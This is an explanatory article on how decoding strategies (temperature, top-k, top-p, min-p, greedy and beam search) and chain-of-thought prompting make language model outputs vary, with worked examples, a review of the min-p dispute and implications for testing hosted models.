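# How chain-of-thought prompting and decoding strategies make language model outputs vary, and what this means for testing

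## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, adjusting it until its probabilities fit how those texts continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work by repeating this operation many times, as do most AI agents (programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions). The model produces only probabilities, so a separate rule has to pick the next piece of text from them, and the result can differ even when the user types the same request twice.

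Differences between a model's outputs matter little in casual use, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to know how often a model makes a certain mistake, or whether an answer came from the model they were billed for. That person first needs to find out where in the process the differences arise.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which is split into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. This limits the choice at each step, but the number of possible texts is still enormous. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently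 from one occasion to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of 20 tokens.

To score the candidates, the model first condenses its whole input into one list of numbers, a vector *h*. Every token *v* in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, *w_v*, which stays the same once training is over. The score of the token is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries, then add up), plus, in some models, a constant for that token: *z_v* = *w_v* · *h* + *b_v*. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

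$$P(v \mid \text{input}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the total equal to one.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-support agent has the words "refund order please" in its input and only four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case to a human, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Their exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because adding the same number to all four would cancel in the division. The gap of 1.15 between the first two makes a lookup about 3.2 times as likely as an escalation. With a gap close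 to zero, the two would be almost equally likely.

In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) warns against reading a language model's probabilities as degrees of truth, because a high probability means that a continuation is typical, and typical text can be wrong.

### One sentence, token by token

The French technology site Clubic explains the next step with the unfinished sentence "Le chat dort sur le…" (the cat sleeps on the…). Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40 per cent to "sofa", 30 per cent to "rug" and 20 per cent to "bed", and spreads the remaining 10 per cent over thousands of other tokens. The decoding strategy is the rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, "sofa", and uses no random numbers. Sampling picks a token at random according to its probability, so "sofa" comes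 up four times in ten and "rug" three times in ten.

To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so "sofa" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.40, "rug" from 0.40 to 0.70, and "bed" from 0.70 to 0.90. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.55, the token is "rug".

"Rug" now joins the input, and the model runs again on "The cat sleeps on the rug", producing a new vector and new logits. Suppose (the figures from here on are invented) that it gives a full stop 0.60 and "by" 0.20, and the draw picks the full stop, which also joins the input. On the third pass, the model gives 0.90 to the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of the text. The draw picks this token, and generation stops. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, notes that the length of an output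 is usually determined during generation, by when the end-of-sequence token is drawn.

This loop is called autoregressive generation. If the first random number had been 0.35, the token would have been "sofa", and the model would have computed every later probability from a sentence that included that word.

The loop also gives the probability of a whole text. The continuation "rug", full stop, end has probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.162. In general, for tokens *w*₁ to *w_T*:

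$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Aboulalaâ points out that if the program draws each token from the model's unaltered probabilities, the finished text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts, even though each step chooses only the next token. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens in which every token had a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so a long sampled answer is unlikely to be repeated word for word, even if one token is much more likely than the others at each step.

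Most decoding strategies change the model's probability distribution before drawing a token from it. Aboulalaâ splits this work into two stages. The rule first reshapes the distribution, for instance by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature or by discarding unlikely tokens, and the program then makes one random draw from the result. The reshaping is ordinary arithmetic and involves no randomness. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines a decoding scheme as only the first stage, a function from logits to a distribution over the next token.

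The random numbers used to pick tokens come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program whose output only looks random. Starting the generator from the same number, called the seed, produces the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with identical weights, input, decoding settings and generator state produce the same text. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities and receive the same random number, so they pick the same token and their inputs still match at the next step. The proof assumes that equal inputs always produce equal logits, but commercial servers do not always meet this condition.

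### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A user can prompt one by asking the model to work step by step or by putting a few solved examples in the input, each with a question, reasoning and an answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) mentions an early finding that such examples alone improved performance in mathematics and logic.

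Reasoning models write a long chain of thought by default because their developers trained them to. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the usual method as reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a correct final answer and so makes similar outputs more probable.

Clubic explains that within a single pass, information moves one way through the layers of the network, and the model cannot go back to an intermediate result. Writing the result as tokens helps because those tokens become part of the input on the next pass, much as a person doing long division on paper can refer back to earlier steps.

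A chain of thought consists of tokens like any others. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) gives its probability as the same product of next-token probabilities, with thousands of factors. Hydari and Iqbal use this to explain that a reasoning path is one particular sequence of tokens, and that two paths differ because different tokens were drawn somewhere along the way. People often speak of a model "exploring reasoning paths", but a standard network contains nothing that selects a line of argument at random. A vendor may build a search around the model that generates several candidates and chooses among them, but that search is outside the network.

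### Three kinds of variation

Suppose the refund agent looked up the order yesterday and escalated the case today. The change could have any of three causes. Someone may have changed the distribution of outputs by editing the prompt or the decoding rule. The distribution may have stayed the same, but the random draw selected a different output. Or small differences in the server's arithmetic may have shifted the probabilities, even though nobody changed a setting. People often confuse these causes, which call for different remedies.

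A configuration is everything a tester fixes for a test: model, prompt, decoding settings, tools and software. Deliberately changing any part of it can alter the output distribution, sometimes drastically. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had models label business texts and found that minor design choices, such as prompt wording or the choice of model, moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They rightly treat agreement across different prompts and agreement among repeated samples from one prompt as separate quantities, since only the second concerns chance.

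A tester can in principle keep the configuration constant. With agents this takes some care, because the input may include search results, stored memories or database entries that change between runs even when the visible request stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying all of this input, since a second run with different input would be a different experiment.

Testers mostly cannot choose the decoding rule for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and the two truncation settings, top-p and top-k, and reasoning is always on in these models. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, the *Claude Fable 5* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, says that the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1, or neither. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires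 developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns it off. Developers must also remove requests for token probabilities. This last restriction probably affects testers the most, because they can no longer read the distribution directly and have to estimate it from repeated outputs.

Chance is the easiest of the three to control on one's own machine, where a tester can switch to greedy decoding, or keep sampling and record the seed. Hosted services give testers less control. OpenAI promises only a best effort to repeat an output when the seed and the other settings match. It also returns a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the server configuration and can change a few times a year when the company updates its infrastructure. The seed setting may also be going away. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed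 parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that one interface marks the setting as deprecated and a newer one lacks it. Without a seed, the tester can only measure the run-to-run variation, by running the same test many times under one configuration and looking at how far the results spread.

The arithmetic is harder to keep constant. Computers round intermediate results, and the order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other customers' requests it is processing, so the logits may differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't change the text. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap their ranking, and then even greedy decoding produces a different text. Setting a seed doesn't prevent these rounding differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies their effect on the token probabilities, where it is visible before any word has changed.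 People who run their own servers can control much of the arithmetic by fixing the software, the numerical precision and the grouping of requests. Customers of a hosted service can record the fingerprint, if they get one, and otherwise have to measure how much the outputs vary. Their measurements will include variation from both rounding and random sampling, which they can't tell apart from outside.

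A chain-of-thought prompt is one of the deliberate changes, since wording such as "think step by step" stays the same on every run. The prompt changes the distributions from which tokens are drawn and adds many more draws between the question and the answer. Under greedy decoding with stable arithmetic, the same chain-of-thought prompt produces the same reasoning and answer every time. Under sampling, experiments are needed to determine whether it makes the final answers more or less alike.

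### Testing and verification

Testing means estimating how a model behaves from a finite number of outputs. A tester who sends the refund request 200 times and counts 14 escalations estimates the escalation rate at 7 per cent. Another 200 requests would probably give a slightly different count. The tester is partly trying to learn how the outputs vary, and a single output, even if carefully reproduced, would provide little information about the rate.

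Verification means establishing that an output has a stated property or origin. The property might be that a piece of code compiles or that an order number exists in the database. Checking the property requires only that output, whether or not the model would write the same thing again.

The obvious way to confirm that a particular model produced a text is to run the model again and compare the outputs, but all three kinds of variation can make them differ even when the model is the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites earlier work that compares deterministic outputs this way to detect whether a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version. A match is good evidence that the provider has not, but a mismatch could result from either a substitution or a heavier load on the server.

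## Temperature and the rules that cut off unlikely tokens

Before it draws a token, a program can make the model's distribution sharper or flatter by dividing every logit by a number *T*, the temperature. Softmax then works as before:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

Take three candidate tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, which gives 87, 12 and 2 per cent. At 2 they halve to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the result is 51, 31 and 19 per cent. (Rounding makes the last two sets add up to 101.)

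*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) states the same rule in terms of probabilities, raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling so that the total is one. Temperature therefore changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but never their ranking. A is 2.7 times as likely as B at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. As *T* approaches zero, A's share approaches 100 per cent, which is greedy decoding. Programs treat a setting of 0 as an instruction to take the top token, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. As *T* grows very large, the share of each of the three tokens approaches a third.

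### Top-k, top-p and min-p

At temperature 2, token C has a 19 per cent chance even though the model ranks it last. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens like C, so most programs also offer truncation. Truncation rules differ in where they set the cutoff, but they all give the unlikely tokens a probability of zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2 and temperature 1, it keeps A and B. Their probabilities add up to 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910, and dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent.

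Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. With *p* = 0.9, A alone falls short at 0.665, but A and B together reach 0.910, so C drops out again. With *p* = 0.95, all three stay.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the top token's, with the fraction chosen by the user. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.665 = 0.133, so the rule keeps B and removes C. Nguyen and colleagues usually recommend a lower fraction of 0.05 to 0.1, which would also keep C.

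All these examples use temperature 1. At any other temperature, the program has to divide the logits by the temperature either before or after truncating. The table gives the chances of A, B and C in per cent.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 67 / 24 / 9 | 51 / 31 / 19 | 51 / 31 / 19 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 73 / 27 / 0 | 62 / 38 / 0 | 62 / 38 / 0 |
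| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 73 / 27 / 0 | 51 / 31 / 19 | 62 / 38 / 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 73 / 27 / 0 | 51 / 31 / 19 | 62 / 38 / 0 |

The order makes no difference to top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. It matters a good deal for top-p. After temperature 2 flattens the distribution, A and B together hold only 81 per cent, so top-p must also keep C to reach 90 per cent. The order also matters for min-p, which keeps a token if its logit is within *T* × ln(1/fraction) of the highest. With a fraction of 0.2, that limit is 1.6 at temperature 1 and 3.2 at temperature 2. C's logit is 2 below the highest, so min-p removes it at temperature 1 and keeps it at temperature 2.

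Programs differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, truncates first (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*). According to Nguyen and colleagues, two other widely used packages, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, apply temperature before min-p. Two testers could therefore both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" yet sample from different distributions. The effect seems to be small at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa tested both orders on seven models and found that accuracy differed by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

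### Why developers cut off the tail

Fan and colleagues used top-k sampling to generate stories in 2018, and Holtzman and colleagues explained a year later why a method like it was necessary. They tested GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and is tiny by present standards. Searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, a failure typical of greedy decoding. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense. For example, when given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model soon wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor complaining about television reporters.

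Holtzman and colleagues attributed the nonsense to what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability. Their individual probabilities hardly matter, but added together they come to more than they should, and a long text gives the program many chances to draw one. If the chance of a bad token is *ε* at every step, the chance of at least one in *n* tokens is

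$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If *ε* is 0.1 per cent, this probability is 18 per cent for 200 tokens, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99 per cent for 5,000. One bad token also makes others more likely, because the model chooses every later token based on text that includes the bad one.

*ε* rises steeply with temperature, because temperature divides the logits inside an exponential. Suppose that one token fits and 50,000 others do not, each with a logit 18 below it. The chance of drawing any of the 50,000 is 0.08 per cent at temperature 1 and 4.6 per cent at 1.3, about 60 times as high. If every step of a 400-token answer looked like this, only about one answer in 7,000 would contain an unsuitable token at temperature 0.7. At temperature 1, about one in four would, and at 1.3 the average answer would contain 18 or 19.

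Top-k removes most of this tail, but a fixed *k* suits some steps better than others. After "she opened the", hundreds of nouns are reasonable, and a small *k* excludes most of them, which makes the text bland. Where only one or two tokens fit, a large *k* includes unsuitable ones, and rescaling then raises their probabilities. Top-p was designed to adjust the size of the set to the distribution. Holtzman and colleagues reported that this set, the nucleus, ranged from one token to about a thousand.

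They tested the idea by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and comparing the probability the model assigned to them with the probability it assigned to human writing. Text sampled from the full distribution was less probable than human text, and top-k text was more probable. Top-p text came closest to human text, and top-p also did best on a score that combined human ratings with a statistical measure of diversity. These results concern open-ended writing by an early model, so they do not show that top-p makes a current model better at answering questions.

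### The dispute over min-p

Top-p can admit many unsuitable tokens at high temperatures. In the same invented example, the one suitable token holds 76 per cent of the probability at temperature 1.5. A top-p of 0.95 must include another 19 percentage points, so it admits about 39,000 of the unsuitable tokens, while min-p with a fraction of 0.05 admits none.

Nguyen and colleagues give a real example in which a model fills in the missing word in a sentence about a rainbow resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent at temperature 1, but only 34.4 per cent at temperature 3. Top-p raised the latter figure to 38.2 per cent. Min-p left only two options, "light" at 80.9 per cent and "sunlight" at 19.1 per cent.

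They then measured accuracy, mainly with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, top-p and min-p were about level at temperature 0.7, with 36.1 and 35.2 per cent. Min-p led by 30.9 to 27.7 at 1.0 and by 18.4 to 0.7 at 1.5, but both had fallen to zero by 3.0. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, min-p stayed between 25 and 29 per cent up to temperature 3, where top-p scored below 1. But GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and the min-p scores mostly indicate that the model was still writing answers a program could read. Mistral Large, a bigger model, is a better test. With min-p it scored 38.2 per cent at temperature 0.5 and 22.8 at temperature 3, while with top-p it scored 40.2 and 2.0.

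The paper also included a human study. After attention checks removed 16 of 70 participants, the remaining 54 rated sets of three stories generated by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better for both.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain temperature sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues have since added to their table. It had also pooled every condition, including one with top-p set to 0.1, which was so strict that the three stories came out almost alike and people rated them lower for it. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded that condition and ran 12 separate comparisons. Min-p scored significantly higher in five of them at the usual 5 per cent level. But 12 independent tests at that level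 have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. After a standard correction for this, the only significant result was that min-p was rated higher for quality than plain sampling at temperature 3.

Their second objection concerned tuning. Someone who tries 20 settings of one method and 10 of another will tend to find a higher best score for the first, even if the two are equally good. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six values of each truncation setting and three seeds. This took about 6,000 A100 GPU hours. They compared the best score each method reached across the same number of settings, and min-p matched the others or did slightly worse. At Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion, they repeated the sweep with a different prompt format, and min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models. In the original paper's creative-writing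 test, judged by another language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study with a new rubric and longer stories, and they regard it as confirmation. Schaeffer and colleagues read the same data differently. Min-p led in some conditions, but its stories scored lower in those conditions than at milder settings.

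Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the rules in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues compare them at the same temperature, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule at its own best temperature. When the temperature is fixed at about 1.5 or higher, min-p has a real advantage. That advantage largely disappears when each rule has its best temperature, because a user who wants correct answers can turn the temperature down. The broader claim that min-p generally gives better and more varied text does not have good support. Schaeffer and colleagues are cautious about claiming that all the methods are equally good after equal tuning, and their own benchmark runs covered only GSM8K.

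### What temperature does to accuracy

Temperatures of 1.5 to 3 are well above what most people use. La Rosa lists defaults of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's API references as of July 2026. La Rosa therefore tested 13 open-weight models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The models, which had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 50 questions from each test three times at each temperature. They were prompted to write a chain of thought, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

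When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The larger losses came almost entirely from missing answers. In those six models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed but wrong answers stayed level or fell. La Rosa used a second model to label Llama-3.1 outputs that reached the limit at 1.3, and every labeled output had degenerated into gibberish. The outputs that reached the limit at 0.7 were coherent but unfinished. This is the pattern one would expect if the total probability of unlikely tokens grows steeply with temperature.

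Training after the initial phase seems to matter. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38.

The truncation results fit the view that min-p helps mainly when a high temperature has already reduced accuracy. In La Rosa's full comparison on six robust models, none of the four truncation rules clearly beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, although with only 50 questions per test, a true gain of up to 9 points remains possible. On the fragile models at 1.3, every rule helped, and the best one brought accuracy back to within 6 points of its level at 0.7. Truncation also helped robust models at higher temperatures. All three in a longer sweep collapsed under plain sampling between 1.3 and 2.0, and truncation delayed or prevented the collapse.

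The study's 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, because La Rosa took the first 50 from a sorted list, but Llama-3.1 again lost far more than two other models on a second set from all 14 subjects. The results may not carry over to reasoning models. Qwen3-8B was among the robust models with its reasoning mode off, but it lost 10 points in a check on 25 questions with the mode on. Such a drop would not be surprising, since a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to draw a bad token, but 25 questions are weak evidence.

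Average accuracy often barely changes at temperatures below 1.0. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, using four larger open-weight models. The share of complete answers changed by no more than 0.46 percentage points for any model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 15.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 16.0 per cent at temperature 1. Testers should be careful with results like this, because the average can stay the same while many answers change from right to wrong and just as many change from wrong to right, and those changes matter to anyone checking a particular answer.

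High temperature can reduce accuracy even after truncation. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) studied high-temperature sampling with top-p or min-p on mathematical problems and traced the lost accuracy to wrong tokens at a few sensitive positions. In a calculation, for example, a wrong digit may be quite probable, so a rule that removes only improbable tokens leaves it in. Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the risk at each position, then used greedy decoding where the risk was high and a high temperature elsewhere. This gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity on mathematical tasks, which suggests that a single temperature for a whole answer is a fairly crude control.

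### What temperature does to diversity

People raise the temperature to get more varied outputs. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) takes 15 samples per prompt at six temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and finds that diversity rises with temperature. Changing the prompt can have as large an effect. Having the model reason in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 produced about as much diversity as having it reason in English at 2.0.

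Raising the temperature can also add variety that the training data doesn't have. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares the variety of a model's continuations with the variety in the texts it learned from. For an OLMo model, it reports that ordinary sampling gave too little variety and that a temperature of about 1.9 was needed to match the overall amount in the training data. At that temperature, however, more of the continuations were unlike anything in the data, and a separate language model rated them less plausible. A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities at every step in the same way, whether or not several continuations would make sense there.

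Temperature can affect the results of simulated surveys, in which researchers ask a model to answer as members of different social groups would. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that at low temperatures, the answers to several questions were concentrated on one or a few options. Higher temperatures largely fixed this but produced more invalid responses. The study's broader conclusions about how well the models represented the groups held at every temperature tested, but the spread of answers to a single question depended partly on the temperature the researchers chose.

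The best temperature also depends on how many attempts a user can make at each question. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. Suppose that, on a test of two questions, a model at a low temperature solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. At a high temperature, it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The average pass@1 is then 45 per cent at the low temperature and 35 per cent at the high one. The average pass@10 is 50 per cent at the low temperature and 83 per cent at the high one, because ten attempts at the high temperature have a 65 per cent chance of solving the second question at least once.

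*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) examines whether a user should spread the attempts over several temperatures. Harder questions are less likely to share a good temperature, so mixing temperatures helps in theory. In practice, the gain over a single temperature was usually modest when that temperature was tuned to the number of attempts. If a benchmark allows many attempts but uses a temperature chosen for one, its score may therefore understate what the model can do.

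### What users of hosted models can still set

Most of these experiments are no longer possible on OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, because the companies have largely withdrawn the sampling settings. In August 2025, Anthropic told users of Claude Opus 4.1 in its *Release Notes* to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It applied the same restriction to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then ended support for temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same removal, so the change is not limited to the largest models.

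Google appears to leave users more choice. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still describes a seed, refers to temperature as something the user can change, and offers penalties that make repeated tokens less likely. Like OpenAI, Google promises only a best effort to repeat a response when the seed is the same. It also notes that changing the temperature can change the response even with the same seed. Temperature reshapes the distribution, so the same random number can pick a different token.

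Intermediary services can hide whether a model used the requested temperature. According to LiteLLM, a package that gives developers one interface to many vendors, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request contains a non-default temperature or top-p. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many vendors, ignores these settings for Claude Opus 4.7 and returns a normal answer. A tester who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter could therefore record the run as greedy decoding when the model used Anthropic's own setting. Sending one request directly to Anthropic would reveal the problem.

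The main control that remains on Claude Fable 5.2 is effort, which Anthropic's migration guide describes as a five-level setting for how deeply the model reasons. Effort also affects the distribution of outputs, but nobody can write its effect as a formula, as one can for temperature. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, so a tester who switches between them without setting effort changes both the model and the effort level. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own general effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used it to compare effort levels before then was probably running the model at the same effort each time.

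The most direct loss for an outside tester who cannot set the temperature is greedy decoding, which would have removed the random draws and left only differences in arithmetic. The tester also cannot repeat an older temperature-zero test on a new model under the same conditions, so part of any difference in scores may come from the decoding rule. La Rosa's check for fragile models is unavailable too, because although it needs no answer key, it compares the number of unfinished outputs at two temperatures. The tester cannot raise the temperature to bring out unusual behaviour either, and the alternative is to draw many more samples at the vendor's setting.

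One advantage of fixed settings is that testers cannot choose an unrealistic temperature, so they are more likely to sample from the distribution that ordinary customers get. But the vendor could change its decoding rule, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a change to the model.

People who run open-weight models themselves keep all these controls, and some have gained new ones. Modular's model-serving software lets users set temperature, top-k and top-p, and applies top-p to the tokens that top-k keeps. It also accepts a separate temperature for the chain of thought, so a tester can vary the reasoning while keeping greedy decoding for the final answer.

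## Greedy decoding, beam search and the search for the most probable text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises a choice. The result may not be the model's most probable text, because a highly probable first token can have improbable continuations.

Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations have probability 0.5 each. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It misses the most probable text, which starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because it discarded B at the first step.

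Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. The user chooses how many, which is called the beam width. At each step, the program extends every partial text by every possible token, multiplies the probabilities and keeps only the most probable results. In practice it adds logarithms instead, because the products soon become too small for a computer to store. With a width of 2, the program keeps both A and B after the first step. It then compares four complete texts, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04, and returns the third. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

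Like greedy decoding, beam search uses no random numbers. It needs more computation, roughly in proportion to the beam width. It can still miss the most probable text if the opening of that text ranks too low at any step to stay in the beam.

### Why the most probable text is often a poor one

Beam search was the usual method in machine translation before chatbots. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) explains that searching for the most probable text makes sense when the input tightly constrains the output, as in translation, while tasks that need creativity may benefit from random draws. But even in translation, a search that was better at finding probable text could produce worse translations.

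Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the most probable translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one it had found, which made an exact search possible. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end-of-sequence token. Even with a width of 100, beam search missed the most probable translation in most cases, and these failures kept its translations usable.

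Short texts have an advantage because their probability is the product of fewer token probabilities. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 1.2 per cent. An empty translation is more probable than that if the end-of-sequence token has a 2 per cent chance at the first step. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows the same problem for an English–German model. Translation quality was highest at a beam width of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short.

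In open-ended writing, searching for the most probable text usually leads to repetition. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the unicorn story and used a beam width of 32, the model soon wrote the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. With widths of 64 or more, it stopped immediately after the prompt, much like the translation model. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

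Good writing, like most random sequences, includes some items that were not the most probable at that step. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet almost every series contains around 40 tails. Similarly, Holtzman and colleagues found that the probabilities of successive tokens rose and fell sharply in human writing but stayed high in beam-search output.

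### Loops in reasoning models

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, loop much less than GPT-2 did, but the problem returned with reasoning models. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), most developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, including DeepSeek for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen team for QwQ-32B.

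Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive text units appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature zero, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76, 49 and 37 per cent of responses, with the smallest model looping most. Hard problems generally caused more loops than easy ones, with rates of 51 and 13 per cent for OpenThinker3-1.5B.

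OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B. At temperature zero, the student looped in 30 per cent of its responses and the teacher in 4 per cent. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

They trained small networks on artificial mazes to show how such errors could cause loops. In one maze, five corridors led from a junction, and one of them reached the goal. At every step, the training examples showed a move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3. Going back was easy to learn, but the network could not learn which corridor was right. It therefore tended to split the 0.7 five ways, giving each corridor about 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, was the most probable single move, so greedy decoding kept choosing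 it. The network reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of mazes, although picking a corridor at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

Raising the temperature broke the loop but did not correct the probabilities. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong corridors, the network reached the goal about 72 per cent of the time at temperature 1. However, its routes averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a network that had learned the examples perfectly.

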